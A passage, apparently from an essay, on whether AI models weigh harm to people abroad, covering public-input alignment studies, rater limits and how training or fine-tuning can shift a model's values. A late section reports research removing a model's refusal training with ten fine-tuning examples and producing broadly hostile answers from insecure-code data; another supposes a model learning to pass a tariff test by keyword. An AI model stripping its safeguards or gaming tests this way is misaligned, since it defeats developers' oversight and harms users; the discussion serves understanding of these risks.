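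The participants didn't read the Model Spec. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec, so this agreement is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

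OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested. One clarified that models may write political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a change that would allow erotica for consenting adults.

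The decision on tailored content is relevant to the contractor's fake posts. Participants judged one answer at a time, and OpenAI notes that they didn't necessarily think about wider effects such as mass political persuasion. If OpenAI had followed their preferences, it might have weakened a rule that protects voters abroad. It was probably right not to, but it made the decision itself and didn't check its final proposals with the participants.

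### Can raters speak for people who are absent?

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria for good answers, many written by survey participants. Some of this material shows how raters treat people outside the conversation, though the survey wasn't designed to measure concern for people in other countries. One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. On average, participants who rated the idea of helping him within the law opposed it, so at least in that case they rejected the view that an assistant should serve any lawful aim.

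Another prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to cover only those advantages unless the user asked for more, while others wanted it to discuss the drawbacks for women. The final criteria included a mention of gender equality. So raters can look after the interests of people who aren't present, but only if they think of them. Hitzig and colleagues warn that these shortened lists of criteria often reflect the dominant views among the participants.

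A larger sample wouldn't solve this for the cocoa growers. If 1,000 raters matched the world's population exactly, about four would be Ghanaian, and probably none would grow cocoa. Raters can also choose only between the answers they see, so if all four draft memos left out the growers, a rater who cared about them couldn't show it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the answers models offer are often too alike to reveal how people's values differ. Its researchers used more varied answers and collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries.

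Models are poor substitutes for missing people. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) finds that models generally imitate people's values more accurately when those people live in richer, better-governed and more individualistic countries. A simulated panel would therefore represent the importing country's shoppers better than the exporting country's farmers.

A better approach might be to ask growers and factory workers what losing a tenth of their income would mean, and let a broader group decide what an assistant should do about such a loss. The broader group could decide without knowing which country would be theirs, an idea from John Rawls. In 2023, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this idea by asking 2,508 people to choose a principle for an AI assistant. Those who didn't know their own position in their group were more likely to want the assistant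 to put the worst-off first.

The developer would have to repeat the exercise from time to time, because many of the teams that OpenAI funded to study public input found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

### Why a trained model may still break the rule

All the reasons OpenAI gives for why its models depart from the Model Spec would apply to a rule about losses abroad. For example, if OpenAI published such a rule tomorrow, officials would keep using models that had never been trained on it.

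Training for one aim can also undermine another, as the experiment on race and gender showed. For example, if officials rate shorter memos higher, the model could learn to drop the sentence about foreign job losses. OpenAI treats conflicts between training and the Spec as serious bugs, but someone has to notice them first, and the growers won't notice this one because they will never see the memo.

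A model trained on examples about tariffs and fishing talks might fail to identify the same kind of harm from a visa rule or a dam. It might also learn to mention foreign job losses whenever a prompt contains the word "tariff", regardless of whether anyone would lose much. It would then pass a test made up of tariff requests, but it would add a pointless warning when asked about a trivial tariff and omit the warning when asked about an export ban that closed foreign factories.

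### Can later changes undo the training?

An operator may be able to switch off the behaviour with a system prompt. Under OpenAI's chain of command, a trade ministry could tell the model to stop mentioning foreign losses if mentioning them were only a default, but it couldn't remove a root-level ban on seeking out captive suppliers. A developer could reasonably make the warning a default and the ban a firm rule, because removing the ban would put the growers at more risk than removing the warning would put an official.

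However, a developer can't rely on a system prompt to remove a slant that training has left in a model. Bladon and Bent told Qwen 2.5 to answer as neutrally as possible, whatever the countries involved. Its preference for China fell by 56% when they asked which country had acted more justifiably, and by 36% when they asked which had acted less justifiably. Salnikov and colleagues also found that simple instructions to avoid bias had only a limited effect.

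A developer can also change the model for a particular customer or country. Anthropic says its constitution covers its main, generally available models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A government could therefore get a version with less concern for outsiders than the public version has.

Fine-tuning on a few examples can undo earlier training. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's safety training. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of selected questions unrelated to code. This effect disappeared when the users in the examples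 had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

Both experiments used old models, and neither tested impartiality between countries. But they show that later training can change more than the customer intends. A ministry that fine-tuned an assistant on thousands of one-sided trade briefs might also make it less careful about harm to foreigners in general. The company hosting the model could mix swapped pairs into the customer's data and repeat the swap test after each round of fine-tuning.

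Nobody can require everyone who uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, to use a version trained to be impartial. Fine-tuning can reduce a national slant in such a model or add one. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released a version of China's DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. A ministry with the same skills could retrain an impartial model to favour its own country. It could also start with a base model that was never trained to be impartial. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that people with suitable hardware and technical ability can run such models.
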